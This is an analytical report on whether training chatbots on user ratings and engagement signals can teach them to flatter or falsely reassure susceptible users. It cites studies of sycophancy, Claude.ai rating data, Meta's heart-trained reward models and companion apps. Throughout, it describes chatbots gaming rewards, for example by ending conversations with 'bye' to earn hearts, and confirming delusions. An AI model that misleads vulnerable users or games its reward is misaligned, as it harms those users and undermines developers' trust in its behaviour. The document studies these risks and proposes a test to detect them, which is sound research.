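The estimate assumes that ratings are independent, that gameable users rate as often as others, that they receive misleading and candid replies equally often, and that the text identifies them perfectly. If either of the last two assumptions fails, many more ratings are needed. If the policy misleads only once in a thousand replies, candid replies are plentiful, so about 710 rated examples of misleading a gameable user would be enough, but collecting them would take about 36 million ratings. If an imperfect cue halves the observed difference in ratings, the number of ratings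 needed roughly quadruples.

The figures indicate only how many ratings it takes for a real difference to exceed the noise. Training involves no significance test, so a policy can pick up a weak or false pattern from fewer. The figures also apply to each pattern separately. If the model treats reassurance about a business plan and reassurance about a rash as unrelated, it needs enough ratings of both, but if it generalises between them, it can pool the evidence.

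### What models can infer from text

Language models can infer a good deal about people from their writing. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested how well models could infer personal attributes from real Reddit profiles. The best result was 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do the same work. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test covered 520 profiles and eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and relationship status, and GPT-4 scored 84.6%.

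In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B. The probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity along directions that probes had found, its answers changed. For example, the model first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

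These accuracies are probably too high for ordinary conversations, because GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat wrote the dialogues under instructions to make the user's attribute show. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds that a high probe score may reflect only what simple features of the text already reveal. He re-examined four well-known probing claims, including the claim that models represent their users' demographics, and found that the text alone largely explains some of them. This matters less for targeting than for whether a model represents its user internally, because a policy can respond to a telling phrase without such a representation. Garg also cites a limit that does apply to targeting: nothing inside a model can carry more information about a user than its input does.

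The results are much weaker for conversations that real people wrote. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a dataset whose 1,500 participants reported their own demographics. They had Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, infer seven traits from single conversations. It beat a baseline of always guessing the most common group on only two traits, gender (58.6 against 49.8 on a 100-point accuracy measure) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). On education it scored 33.0, against 59.7 for the baseline. Probes on two smaller models did better than guessing but were still poor.

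The studies gave the models different amounts of evidence. A Reddit profile can contain many posts, and annotators assigned the attributes by hand, which probably favoured traits that show in the text. A single PRISM conversation may contain nothing about the participant's schooling. PRISM's participants were also paid, and may have revealed less than people who bring a real problem to a chatbot.

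None of these studies tested whether a model can tell who is gameable. If a model could, and was equally accurate for gameable users and others, it would have to be right about 97.5% of the time to meet the worked example's threshold, because it would then identify 97.5% of gameable users and wrongly flag 2.5% of others, a ratio of 39. At 85% accuracy, it would be less than six times as likely to flag a gameable user as anyone else, far below the threshold. But a policy doesn't have to classify everyone. It can be candid by default and mislead only the few users whose messages leave little doubt that they are gameable. People may also be more open about what they want to hear than about their age or income, since they often ask for it.

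Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that a model's advice can vary greatly between conversations without the model inferring who the user is. They added the same questions, including what salary to ask for, to the end of different conversations. The average recommended salary differed by at most $883 between demographic groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The conversation's topic was generally the best predictor of the answer. For example, one model recommended higher salaries to people who had been discussing luxury travel than to people who had been discussing job searches. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, examined how stereotyped cues, such as a question about beer, affect what a model assumes about a user.

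The models in the salary test had not been specially trained to treat these topics differently. If users happened to approve of misleading replies when a particular topic or turn of phrase came up, training on their ratings could strengthen a model's tendency to respond differently to it, just as the laboratory policy learned from ratings to respond to a favourite colour.

### Why a uniform habit may come first

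Even where ratings would reward targeting, a policy may first learn a milder habit that it applies to everyone. If softening criticism raised approval from 60% to 62% among all users, the difference would take about 18,600 ratings to detect by the formula above. That is an eighth of the number needed to detect a 5-point difference among 2% of users.

Common behaviours also grow faster at first. It follows from the analysis by Shapira and colleagues that when optimisation is weak, the frequency of a behaviour changes by roughly

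k · p · (1 − p) · D,

where p is how often the policy already does it and D is its advantage in average reward. If the policy softens criticism in 30% of replies, with an advantage of 0.02, the change is 0.0042k. If it falsely reassures a plainly gameable user once in a thousand replies, with an advantage of 0.5, the change is 0.0005k, and only in the few conversations with such users. The mild habit starts about eight times faster and spreads through every conversation.

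The formula treats each conversation separately, so it leaves out the kind of spillover between conversations that OpenAI found with its goblin metaphors. Other users' ratings would have to undo that spillover before a policy could target anyone.

Some general habits already produce different answers for different people. Shapira and colleagues point out that pooled data can teach a model to agree with whatever view the user expresses, even when the data cover both sides of an issue. They tested how often reward models score such agreement above correction, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. Public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On the rest, the correcting replies scored higher, so agreeing every time would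 have reduced the reward. A policy trained against these reward models would do best by agreeing in some conversations and correcting the user in others, though the choice need not depend on the type of user.

Stronger optimisation can make false reassurance of gameable users more common than softened criticism. With k = 20 in the formula for the trained policy, softened criticism rises only from 30% to 39% of replies. False reassurance rises from 0.1% to about 96% for a plainly gameable user, and falls to about one in three million for a user who is plainly not gameable. The two behaviours become equally common at a k of about 13 when the gameable user's text is fully visible to the chatbot. If the developer stops training before that point, the chatbot will mostly have learned to soften its criticism for everyone.

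## Who rates deployed chatbots and which answers they reward

The calculations above assume, without data, that gameable users rate as often as everyone else and approve of false reassurance far more than other users do. Developers publish little about who rates their chatbots, but several recent studies have measured how often people rate and which replies they favour.

### Few replies get a rating

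*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. Users pressed a thumbs button on about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations. The study's averages imply some 370 users, so at most a third of them rated anything. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports on a public tool that uses Claude Opus 4.6 to review research papers. Readers liked 1.5% of its comments and disliked 1.0%. Both tools serve specialists, and people may rate a general chatbot more or less often.

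People also react in words, but they rarely write praise. In the conversations behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback, because satisfied users often just leave. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that praise was also rare in two public collections of chat logs, while later messages often contained complaints. Thumbs ratings are more often positive. The paper-review tool got 1.44 likes for every dislike, and thumbs-up outnumber thumbs-down by about four to one on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Dissatisfied users have a reason to write again, whereas satisfied users may only press a button. A chatbot trained on written reactions would therefore learn mostly from complaints, and one trained on thumbs would learn mostly from approval.

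In the chat logs, the messages whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than a random sample. Some of those users may have been thanking the chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused.

Users who recognise a dangerous reply may not give it a thumbs-down, so the ratings that could discourage such replies may be missing where they matter most. In the user tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used thumbs to rate unhelpful or irrelevant replies. When a reply seemed potentially harmful, some instead looked for a reporting option or a customer-support link, especially if they thought the thumbs were only a vote.

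### The ratings on Claude.ai

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One Claude model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade. This is a lenient test, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases.

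About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for reality distortion, where Claude confirms delusional beliefs or fabricates information. About 1 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. It was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations.

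The researchers also graded user traits like those of the gameable patients in the laboratory. According to Anthropic, signs that a user treated Claude as an authority, even mild ones, appeared in about 0.6% of conversations. Signs of attachment and signs of dependence each appeared in a little under 1%. The share of users who ever write this way could be larger than these shares of conversations. The laboratory figure of 2% is therefore plausible as a share of users with such traits, though having the traits doesn't make a user gameable.

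A model could recognise these traits from a single transcript, so the text contains cues to them. Summaries of the conversations include the remark "you're the only one who understands", which is close to what the first café owner wrote.

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of them. The rate was higher for interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, in all three categories and consistently across topics. Because the average was 79.8%, the rate for these interactions could exceed it by at most about 20 percentage points.

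Ratings fell well below average when the text showed that a user's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted, often because the user expressed regret. When users had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed. This fits one reason Williams and colleagues gave for why users reward misleading replies, which is that people rate a reply before any harm has shown.

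If 2% of the ratings in the sample came from gameable users, about 11,000 would be theirs, enough to contain a useful signal about a small group. Misleading replies may also be more common than the one in a thousand assumed earlier. About 1 in 200 ordinary conversations showed moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, which includes validating questionable beliefs. At that rate, detecting a 5-point difference would take about seven million ratings instead of the 36 million estimated earlier. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how long it takes to collect that many, because the researchers drew nearly the same number of ratings from each month.

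### What the comparison leaves open

A conversation can have disempowerment potential without containing a misleading reply. If a user repeatedly asks Claude what to text a partner and sends its drafts unchanged, the researchers count this as potential for action distortion, even if the drafts contain nothing false. Reality distortion is the category closest to misleading the user, and users also gave conversations in that category above-average ratings.

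Part of the difference may come from timing. Approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and disempowerment potential also became more common, especially after May 2025. Interactions with such potential therefore came disproportionately from months when approval was higher overall. But even if all of them dated from June 2025 or later, timing would explain only about three points of the difference.

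The study compares different conversations, so it doesn't show how different users would rate the same reply. The ratings of misleading replies come from an unknown mix of susceptible and other users, so they don't show how often each group approves. They also come disproportionately from people who wanted the reply. In the conversations with potential for reality distortion, users typically sought validation and then built on it.

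The first café owner could easily appear in such data with a thumbs-up for false reassurance. The second asked what she was missing, so the chatbot would probably have answered her candidly, leaving her no false reassurance to rate. Without ratings from users like her, false reassurance looks more popular than it would if everyone received it. The data therefore show that users reward some misleading replies, but not that gameable users reward them more than others would.

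Anthropic could get closer to an answer with its existing labels, for example by checking whether reality distortion raises approval more when the user treats Claude as an authority than when the user doesn't. But users would still have chosen their own conversations, so only an experiment that assigned replies at random could show how each group responds to the same reply.

### Experiments with sycophantic chatbots

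*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

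In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 had three experiments and 2,405 participants.

The participants probably did not know they were rewarding flattery, since they described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the other one. Telling users that a chatbot is sycophantic may not be enough to protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw such a chatbot without reducing its effect on them.

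The live experiment favoured flattery because the alternative was a model instructed to condemn the participant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a gentler alternative. In that study, 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three with different instructions and one with none. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful. On five-point scales, participants still rated it 0.78 points lower for respect than the version without instructions, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust.

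Human participants' ratings of the most sycophantic version of the model and the model without instructions did not differ significantly. The two did behave differently in a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The model without instructions ended up correct 59.6% of the time, and the most sycophantic version only 8.7%. People may not reward extra flattery once a chatbot is already agreeable, or these participants may not have encountered the difference because they were discussing opinions, not facts. In either case, these ratings would discourage bluntness much more than they would encourage extreme flattery.

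### Do some people like it more than others?

If sycophancy raised everyone's ratings by the same amount, training on those ratings would teach a chatbot to be equally sycophantic to everyone. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that the effect is similar across users. They tested whether age, gender, personality, attitudes to AI and other traits changed the effect of sycophancy on people's ratings, and none did so significantly. Some traits, including gender and agreeableness, were related to the ratings themselves. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a conceptual review, cites earlier work in which women often judged flattering feedback more favourably than men did.

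These tests could easily have missed a small group with unusual tastes. Two per cent of the 800 people in the live experiment is 16, about eight for each version of the chatbot. The researchers also didn't measure gullibility or dependence on a chatbot, the traits that defined gameable users in the laboratory. Each participant used only one version, so nobody could show a preference between them.

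*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) provides clearer evidence that tastes differ. In one of its studies, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%, and the other 45.4% picked one of the others. People who picked the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

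People's comments are divided in the same way. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants appreciated compliments and agreement, while others distrusted what they saw as a "yes man". In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users complained that constant validation made the chatbot's feedback meaningless, while others found the validation therapeutic.

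A conversation's topic would be a poor cue to which group a user belongs to, because it did not significantly predict which AI the 500 participants chose. Explicit requests for criticism might be a better cue.

The 2% example works out differently when the split is this even. Suppose mild flattery raises approval among people who like it by as much as it lowers approval among everyone else. If 54.6% like it, flattery raises average approval even when the chatbot knows nothing about the user. The chatbot would then learn to flatter by default and to be candid only when it saw a cue, such as a user writing "tell me what I'm missing". But liking an agreeable style is very different from rewarding a harmful falsehood, and none of these experiments measured how many people would reward one.

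### When gameable users rate more often

If gameable users make up a share p of all users and rate m times as often as the others, their share of the ratings is

s = m · p / (m · p + 1 − p).

With p = 2% and m = 5, the share of ratings that come from gameable users, s, is 0.10 / 1.08, or 9.3%. In the worked example, false reassurance earned the higher expected reward once the odds that a rating came from a gameable user reached 4 to 5. At a 9.3% share, a cue needs to be only about 8 times as common among gameable users as among others to reach those odds, down from 39 times. Detecting a 5-point difference also takes fewer ratings. The table's estimate of that number keeps the earlier assumptions, including a cue that identifies gameable users perfectly.

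| Gameable users' rating rate, relative to others | Their share of ratings | How many times as common the cue must be among them | Total ratings needed to detect a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.4% | 196 | 723,000 |
| Equal | 2.0% | 39 | 147,000 |
| Double | 3.9% | 20 | 75,000 |
| Five times | 9.3% | 8 | 32,000 |
| Ten times | 16.9% | 4 | 17,000 |

No public study has measured this rate for gameable users, and the Claude.ai data are only weak evidence about vulnerable ones. Signs of moderate vulnerability appeared in about 4% of rated interactions by November 2025, but in only about 1.8% of ordinary conversations that December. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing the two samples directly, because raters select themselves and may choose unusual conversations. The difference could arise because vulnerable people rate more often, or because everyone is more inclined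 to rate an emotional conversation. Even if vulnerable users did rate twice as often, that would not establish the value of m for gameable users.

Any targeting also becomes less precise when gameable users rate more often than others. Suppose that 20% of gameable users and 2.5% of other users write a certain phrase. If gameable users rate five times as often, false reassurance raises the average rating in conversations with that phrase by about half a point. But about six in seven of the people who write the phrase are not gameable. If every user counted equally, false reassurance would lower approval in these conversations by about 27 points. This loss doesn't show up in the ratings because the people who dislike the reply rarely rate it.

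A developer could correct for heavy raters by limiting how much each user's ratings count, but only if it knows which ratings come from the same person. Anthropic would have to apply the limit before it unlinks conversations from user IDs, because heavy raters are harder to detect afterwards.

Missing thumbs-down ratings have a similar effect. Suppose both groups rate equally often, except that half of the non-gameable users who dislike false reassurance report it elsewhere or close the chat instead of rating it. Recorded approval among non-gameable users then rises from 20% to 33%, and their objections carry less weight in the pooled average. False reassurance is now rewarded once about 27% of the users in similar conversations are gameable, compared with 44% before, so the cue has to be about 18 times as common among gameable users as among others. If gameable users also rate five times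 as often, the cue only has to be about three and a half times as common.

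## What reward models trained on user reactions learn

A reward model trained on the reactions of a product's users scores the many replies those users never rate. To reward a chatbot for misleading only susceptible users, it would have to learn which cues change the reply that users prefer.

Meta has published the most detailed account of a reward model trained on user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the model on heart reactions to Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. They then used it to train new versions of the chatbot, which they tested on live users.

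### Hearts as ratings

A Meta AI user can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and about 0.1% of replies get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether people came back. If a new user's ratio of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

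The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a reply gets a heart, which they call P[Love]. This is an estimate of the average rating E[r | x, y] from earlier, with r equal to 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. Each of the million training examples consisted of up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. The inputs they list include no user ID. The researchers oversampled hearts so that 10% of the examples had one. This multiplies the odds of a heart by the same factor, about 111, in every conversation, so it inflates the predictions without changing which reply scores higher.

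Ten turns can contain many cues. The first café owner's complaint about negative people, for example, would still be in the reward model's input if he had made it six messages earlier.

Hearts also differ from thumbs in a way that makes targeting easier to reward. A user who dislikes a reply can only withhold a heart, and most users withhold it anyway. Suppose that gameable users give hearts to 0.5% of falsely reassuring replies and 0.1% of candid ones, while other users give them to 0.05% and 0.1%. (These rates are invented.) False reassurance then earns more hearts once the share q of gameable users in similar conversations satisfies

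q · 0.4 > (1 − q) · 0.05, that is, q > 11%.

The threshold was 44% with the thumbs in the earlier example. If 2% of all users are gameable, a cue now has to be only about six times as common among them as among others, instead of 39 times. The threshold would rise only to 20% even if other users never gave false reassurance a heart, because they gave candour so few hearts that replacing it with false reassurance would lose few.

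The number of hearts is a tighter limit. Suppose gameable users gave 2% of the 100,000 hearts in the training set, or 2,000, and one reply in 200 is misleading, in line with the Claude.ai figure for reality distortion. If these users were no more likely to give hearts to misleading replies than to others, about 10 of their hearts would be on misleading replies. If they were twice as likely, about 20 would be. That difference only just stands out from chance, and the 20 hearts would be scattered over many subjects.

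### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety reward model, both trained on paid annotators' judgements. The versions differed in the weight they gave to P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies and was trained on the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The researchers then ran an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, with at least a million prompts per version.

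| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the smaller increase means roughly 1,097 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is under 1% to about 19% for the smaller increase and 19% to 37% for the larger one. These intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, even though one person can send many.

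The researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because scores fitted to comparisons have no natural zero. If the scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a fall of 0.25 means that an average reply from the version trained most heavily on hearts would lose to one from the baseline about 56% of the time.

The weights may also make the safeguards look stronger than they were. Han and colleagues treated helpfulness, safety and hearts as separate tasks, each with its own reward model and prompts. As they describe it, P[Love] alone determined the score on a hearts prompt. On those prompts, the user-reaction weight w from the earlier inequality would be 1, and the other two reward models could limit the policy's behavior only through its training on other prompts. The safety data in the laboratory experiment probably had a similar weakness.

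P[Love], the reward model trained on heart reactions, sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users seldom give a heart when a chatbot turns them down. The researchers tried removing such data with a small safety classifier before training the reward model, but here too filtering reduced the bias only marginally. They kept the data and relied on the safety reward instead.

### Habits for everyone

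Training on heart reactions mainly taught the chatbot to be cheerful and to say goodbye. Its replies became more positive and used more exclamation marks. Both versions trained this way asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one that gave hearts more weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. People often gave a heart as a conversation ended, so a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have one in the training data, and the chatbot learned to earn the reward by ending conversations itself.

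It helps to split a reward model's score into three parts:

R(x, y) = A(x) + B(y) + T(x, y).

A(x) depends only on the conversation x, and is high when the user gives hearts freely. B(y) depends only on the reply y, and is high for a warm goodbye. T(x, y) depends on how the two combine. It mostly reflects whether the reply fits the question, but it would also include any tendency of gameable users to reward false reassurance more than other users do.

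Training compares replies to the same prompt, so A(x) adds the same amount to each and cancels out. If B(y) is high for some kind of reply, the policy learns to give that kind of reply to everyone. It can learn to mislead only susceptible users only if T(x, y) makes the advantage of a misleading reply depend on a cue about the user. The goodbyes look like an effect of B(y). They were more common after unclear messages, perhaps because a goodbye is harder to fit into the answer to a clear question, but that is a difference between messages, not types of user.

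Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Relationship conversations also stood out in the Claude.ai study, so targeting would matter in these uses. But the same person may ask for a recipe in one conversation and for comfort in another, and each topic attracts both gameable users and others. A warmer tone would produce the same pattern if everyone liked warmth more in emotional conversations. Meta would have to compare types of user within a single topic to find a difference between them.

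Han and colleagues tested the reward model on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the reply with the heart higher 85% of the time. The two replies usually came from different conversations, so the model could do well through A(x) alone, by recognising affectionate conversations. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live rate of hearts. The model therefore predicts well how users as a whole will react to a new version, but it could do so while badly misjudging how a small group will react.

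The researchers tested whether ratings of single replies can teach a model to rank replies to the same prompt. They took an open dataset in which people had compared pairs of replies, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it by whether people had preferred it. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. But the random choice made a positive label equally likely for every prompt, so the model had no A(x) to learn. A model trained on real hearts could also reduce its errors by learning which conversations attract hearts.

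P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It could still reward false reassurance, which it could recognise by tone. This weakness may be specific to training on heart reactions. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, trained on how people responded to chatbots in real conversations, outperformed some with 70 billion on standard tests. It attributes part of this to users objecting to long but incorrect answers. Such complaints provide negative feedback, which hearts don't. However, the standard tests don't show whether the scores these models give replies depend on the type of user.

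### Shortcuts in Meta's character chatbots

A later account from Meta describes the same kind of problem in more detail. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, worked on the AI characters that people chat with for fun or company on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart or thumbs-up, add a thumbs-down, or write feedback. Each model's input included the character's instructions and the conversation history. The researchers concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

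- Users often skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the use.
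- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, and too little to the latest reply.

The preferences for long answers and for flattery fall mostly under B(y), and would make the chatbot worse for everyone. Recognising what the chatbot is being used for, or the user's earlier mood, falls under A(x). It makes the reward model's predictions more accurate but gives the policy nothing to learn. None of these problems is targeting, but Nie and colleagues don't report looking for it. They do show that a reward model trained on user reactions can pick up cues from earlier in a conversation, including the user's mood.

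A(x) can still affect training when a developer uses scores to choose which conversations to train on. At one point, Nie and colleagues selected prompts with low average scores from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, and ended up with four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. Choosing conversations by predicted hearts could similarly select too many from users who give hearts freely.

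Nie and colleagues made annotators' preferences the main reward. They used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores for choosing which candidate replies to train on. They did this partly because one version of the chatbot, V12, had failed. In 70.7% of comparisons, the reward model for user traffic scored V12's reply above the previous version's, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. That limit protects against exploiting a reward model's errors, but it wouldn't protect gameable users who really do rate misleading replies higher, because the reward model would be predicting their ratings correctly.

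### Chai and other companion apps

Companies that make companion apps, where people chat with artificial friends or characters, have trained on engagement for longer. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the system behind the Chai app. Its small reward models learned from 50 million partial conversations with automatically collected labels, such as whether the user kept talking or pressed a button to regenerate the reply. The chatbot wrote four replies each time, and the app showed the one that scored highest. The chatbot itself was not trained on these scores.

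Conversations became up to 70% longer. In a separate 30-day test, the best reward model predicted whether the user would both continue the conversation and accept the reply without regenerating it. Compared with using no reward model, it lengthened conversations by 17% and raised the share of new users still active on day 30 by 30%. A reward model that predicted only whether the user would continue lengthened conversations by 24% but raised that share by only 12%.

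Nearly every reply gets a label this way, including replies to the many users who never press a rating button. But these labels can be a very poor measure of what is good for a user. If the bereaved man from the introduction took the chatbot's advice and closed the app to call a doctor, the advice would be labeled a failure, whereas a vague, soothing reply that kept him talking would be labeled a success.

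Two features of Chai's 2023 system limited how well it could target susceptible users. First, the reward model usually received only the last 256 tokens, or about 190 words, so it couldn't use earlier cues. Doubling this to 512 tokens produced no measurable gain in conversation length, which suggests that these small models benefited little from older messages. Second, the system chose among four replies, which can't make any reply more than four times as common. If the chatbot misled a user once in a thousand replies, selection could raise this to at most four in a thousand. Training the policy has no such limit.

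Companion apps have disclosed less detail since then. Chai Research's *Applied Research* lists methods that include reward models and direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse replies, and names engagement and monetization as the metrics that better AI improves. The company's *AI Post Training* describes its models as optimised for user retention. If Chai now trains its policy on user reactions, the fourfold limit no longer applies, but the list of methods doesn't establish that it does. According to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Chai and three other companies in October 2025 to explain how they protect children. The notices covered safety systems and processes, not what the companies' reward models favour.

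MiniMax, which makes the companion app Talkie, interprets the regenerate button differently from Chai. According to MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, people press it most at turning points in a story, such as a confession, to get their own "perfect moment". A discarded reply may therefore be good but not what this user wanted. Regeneration also produces two replies to the same person in the same conversation. If the company records which one the user keeps, A(x) cancels out of the comparison, and the data are much more informative than scattered hearts about which users want which replies.

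### Swapping the cue

A developer could test directly whether its reward model has learned to score replies differently for different users by keeping two replies fixed and changing only what the conversation reveals about the user.

1. Write a falsely reassuring reply f and a candid reply c to the same question, and match them for length and warmth.
2. Write two versions of the earlier conversation that differ only in the cue. Here x₁ might contain "everyone else is so negative, you're the only one who gets it", and x₂ "tell me what I'm missing".
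3. Score both replies after both versions, and calculate

Δ = [R(x₁, f) − R(x₁, c)] − [R(x₂, f) − R(x₂, c)].

4. Repeat with many questions and cues, and with irrelevant changes of wording for comparison.

A(x) and B(y) cancel out of Δ, so only T(x, y) remains. Suppose the scores after x₁ are −3.1 for false reassurance and −3.6 for candour, and after x₂ they are −4.4 and −4.1. Then Δ is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, and the higher-scoring reply changes from false reassurance to candour. If x₁ had raised both scores by the same amount, Δ would be zero, even though the reward model would still score replies to the two users differently.

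Without matching for warmth, a positive Δ could mean only that the reward model had learned to score gentler replies higher for users who ask for gentleness, as it should. The developer should also run the test on the combined reward, since other scores may outweigh the flip. Finding no flip would be informative only about the cues tested, and hand-written cues would miss something as arbitrary as a favourite colour. To cover such cues, the developer could take real conversation histories from users who rewarded misleading replies and from users who didn't, and place each before the same question.

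No developer appears to have published this test on a reward model trained on user reactions, but several studies come close. *DynaCF* (2026) does the reverse, keeping the prompt fixed and changing surface features of the preferred reply, such as formatting or tone, to see whether the reward model's preference flips. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps the pair of replies fixed, reverses the preferences in the user's history, and measures how often the prediction flips. However, it tests reward models built to personalise, and its test cases follow a dataset's own preference rules. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), changing a simulated user's history sharply reduced the predicted interest in related items, but the model predicts reactions to recommended items, not to true or false replies.

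In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of the user change how ordinary reward models score replies. They had three public reward models score one GPT-4o reply to each of 127 questions, both with no description and with each of six psychological profiles. Describing the user as distressed and vulnerable raised the scores from one model, ArmoRM, by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered those from another, Skywork, by 1.12.

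Harry and colleagues conclude that a chatbot trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable users, and one trained with Skywork would learn to deprioritise them. Their data don't establish this, because they scored only one reply to each question. If a description of the user shifts the scores of all replies equally, the shift is part of A(x) and doesn't affect training. Some of the effect may also come from including any description at all, since Skywork lowered its scores almost as much for a driven, assertive user (1.02). Scoring a second, contrasting reply to each question would turn their experiment into a cue-swap test.

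Outsiders can't run the test on Meta's reward models without access to them, and open alternatives are scarce. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Chai is a partial exception, because Irvine and colleagues released their models with anonymised conversations and engagement labels. Outsiders could use these to test whether a reward model trained on real users' behaviour changes its preference in response to a cue, as long as the cue fits into the last 256 tokens.

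## What reward models trained on paid raters learn

People paid to judge replies usually have no stake in the conversation. A rater who reads the first café owner's messages won't lose any savings if the café fails, so false reassurance doesn't comfort the rater. Raters' judgements could still teach a chatbot to mislead certain users, or they could discourage this when users' own reactions reward it.

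### What the model can know about a rater

Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model generally has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can't tailor the reply to one rater's weaknesses, so it can only learn tricks that work on average across raters.

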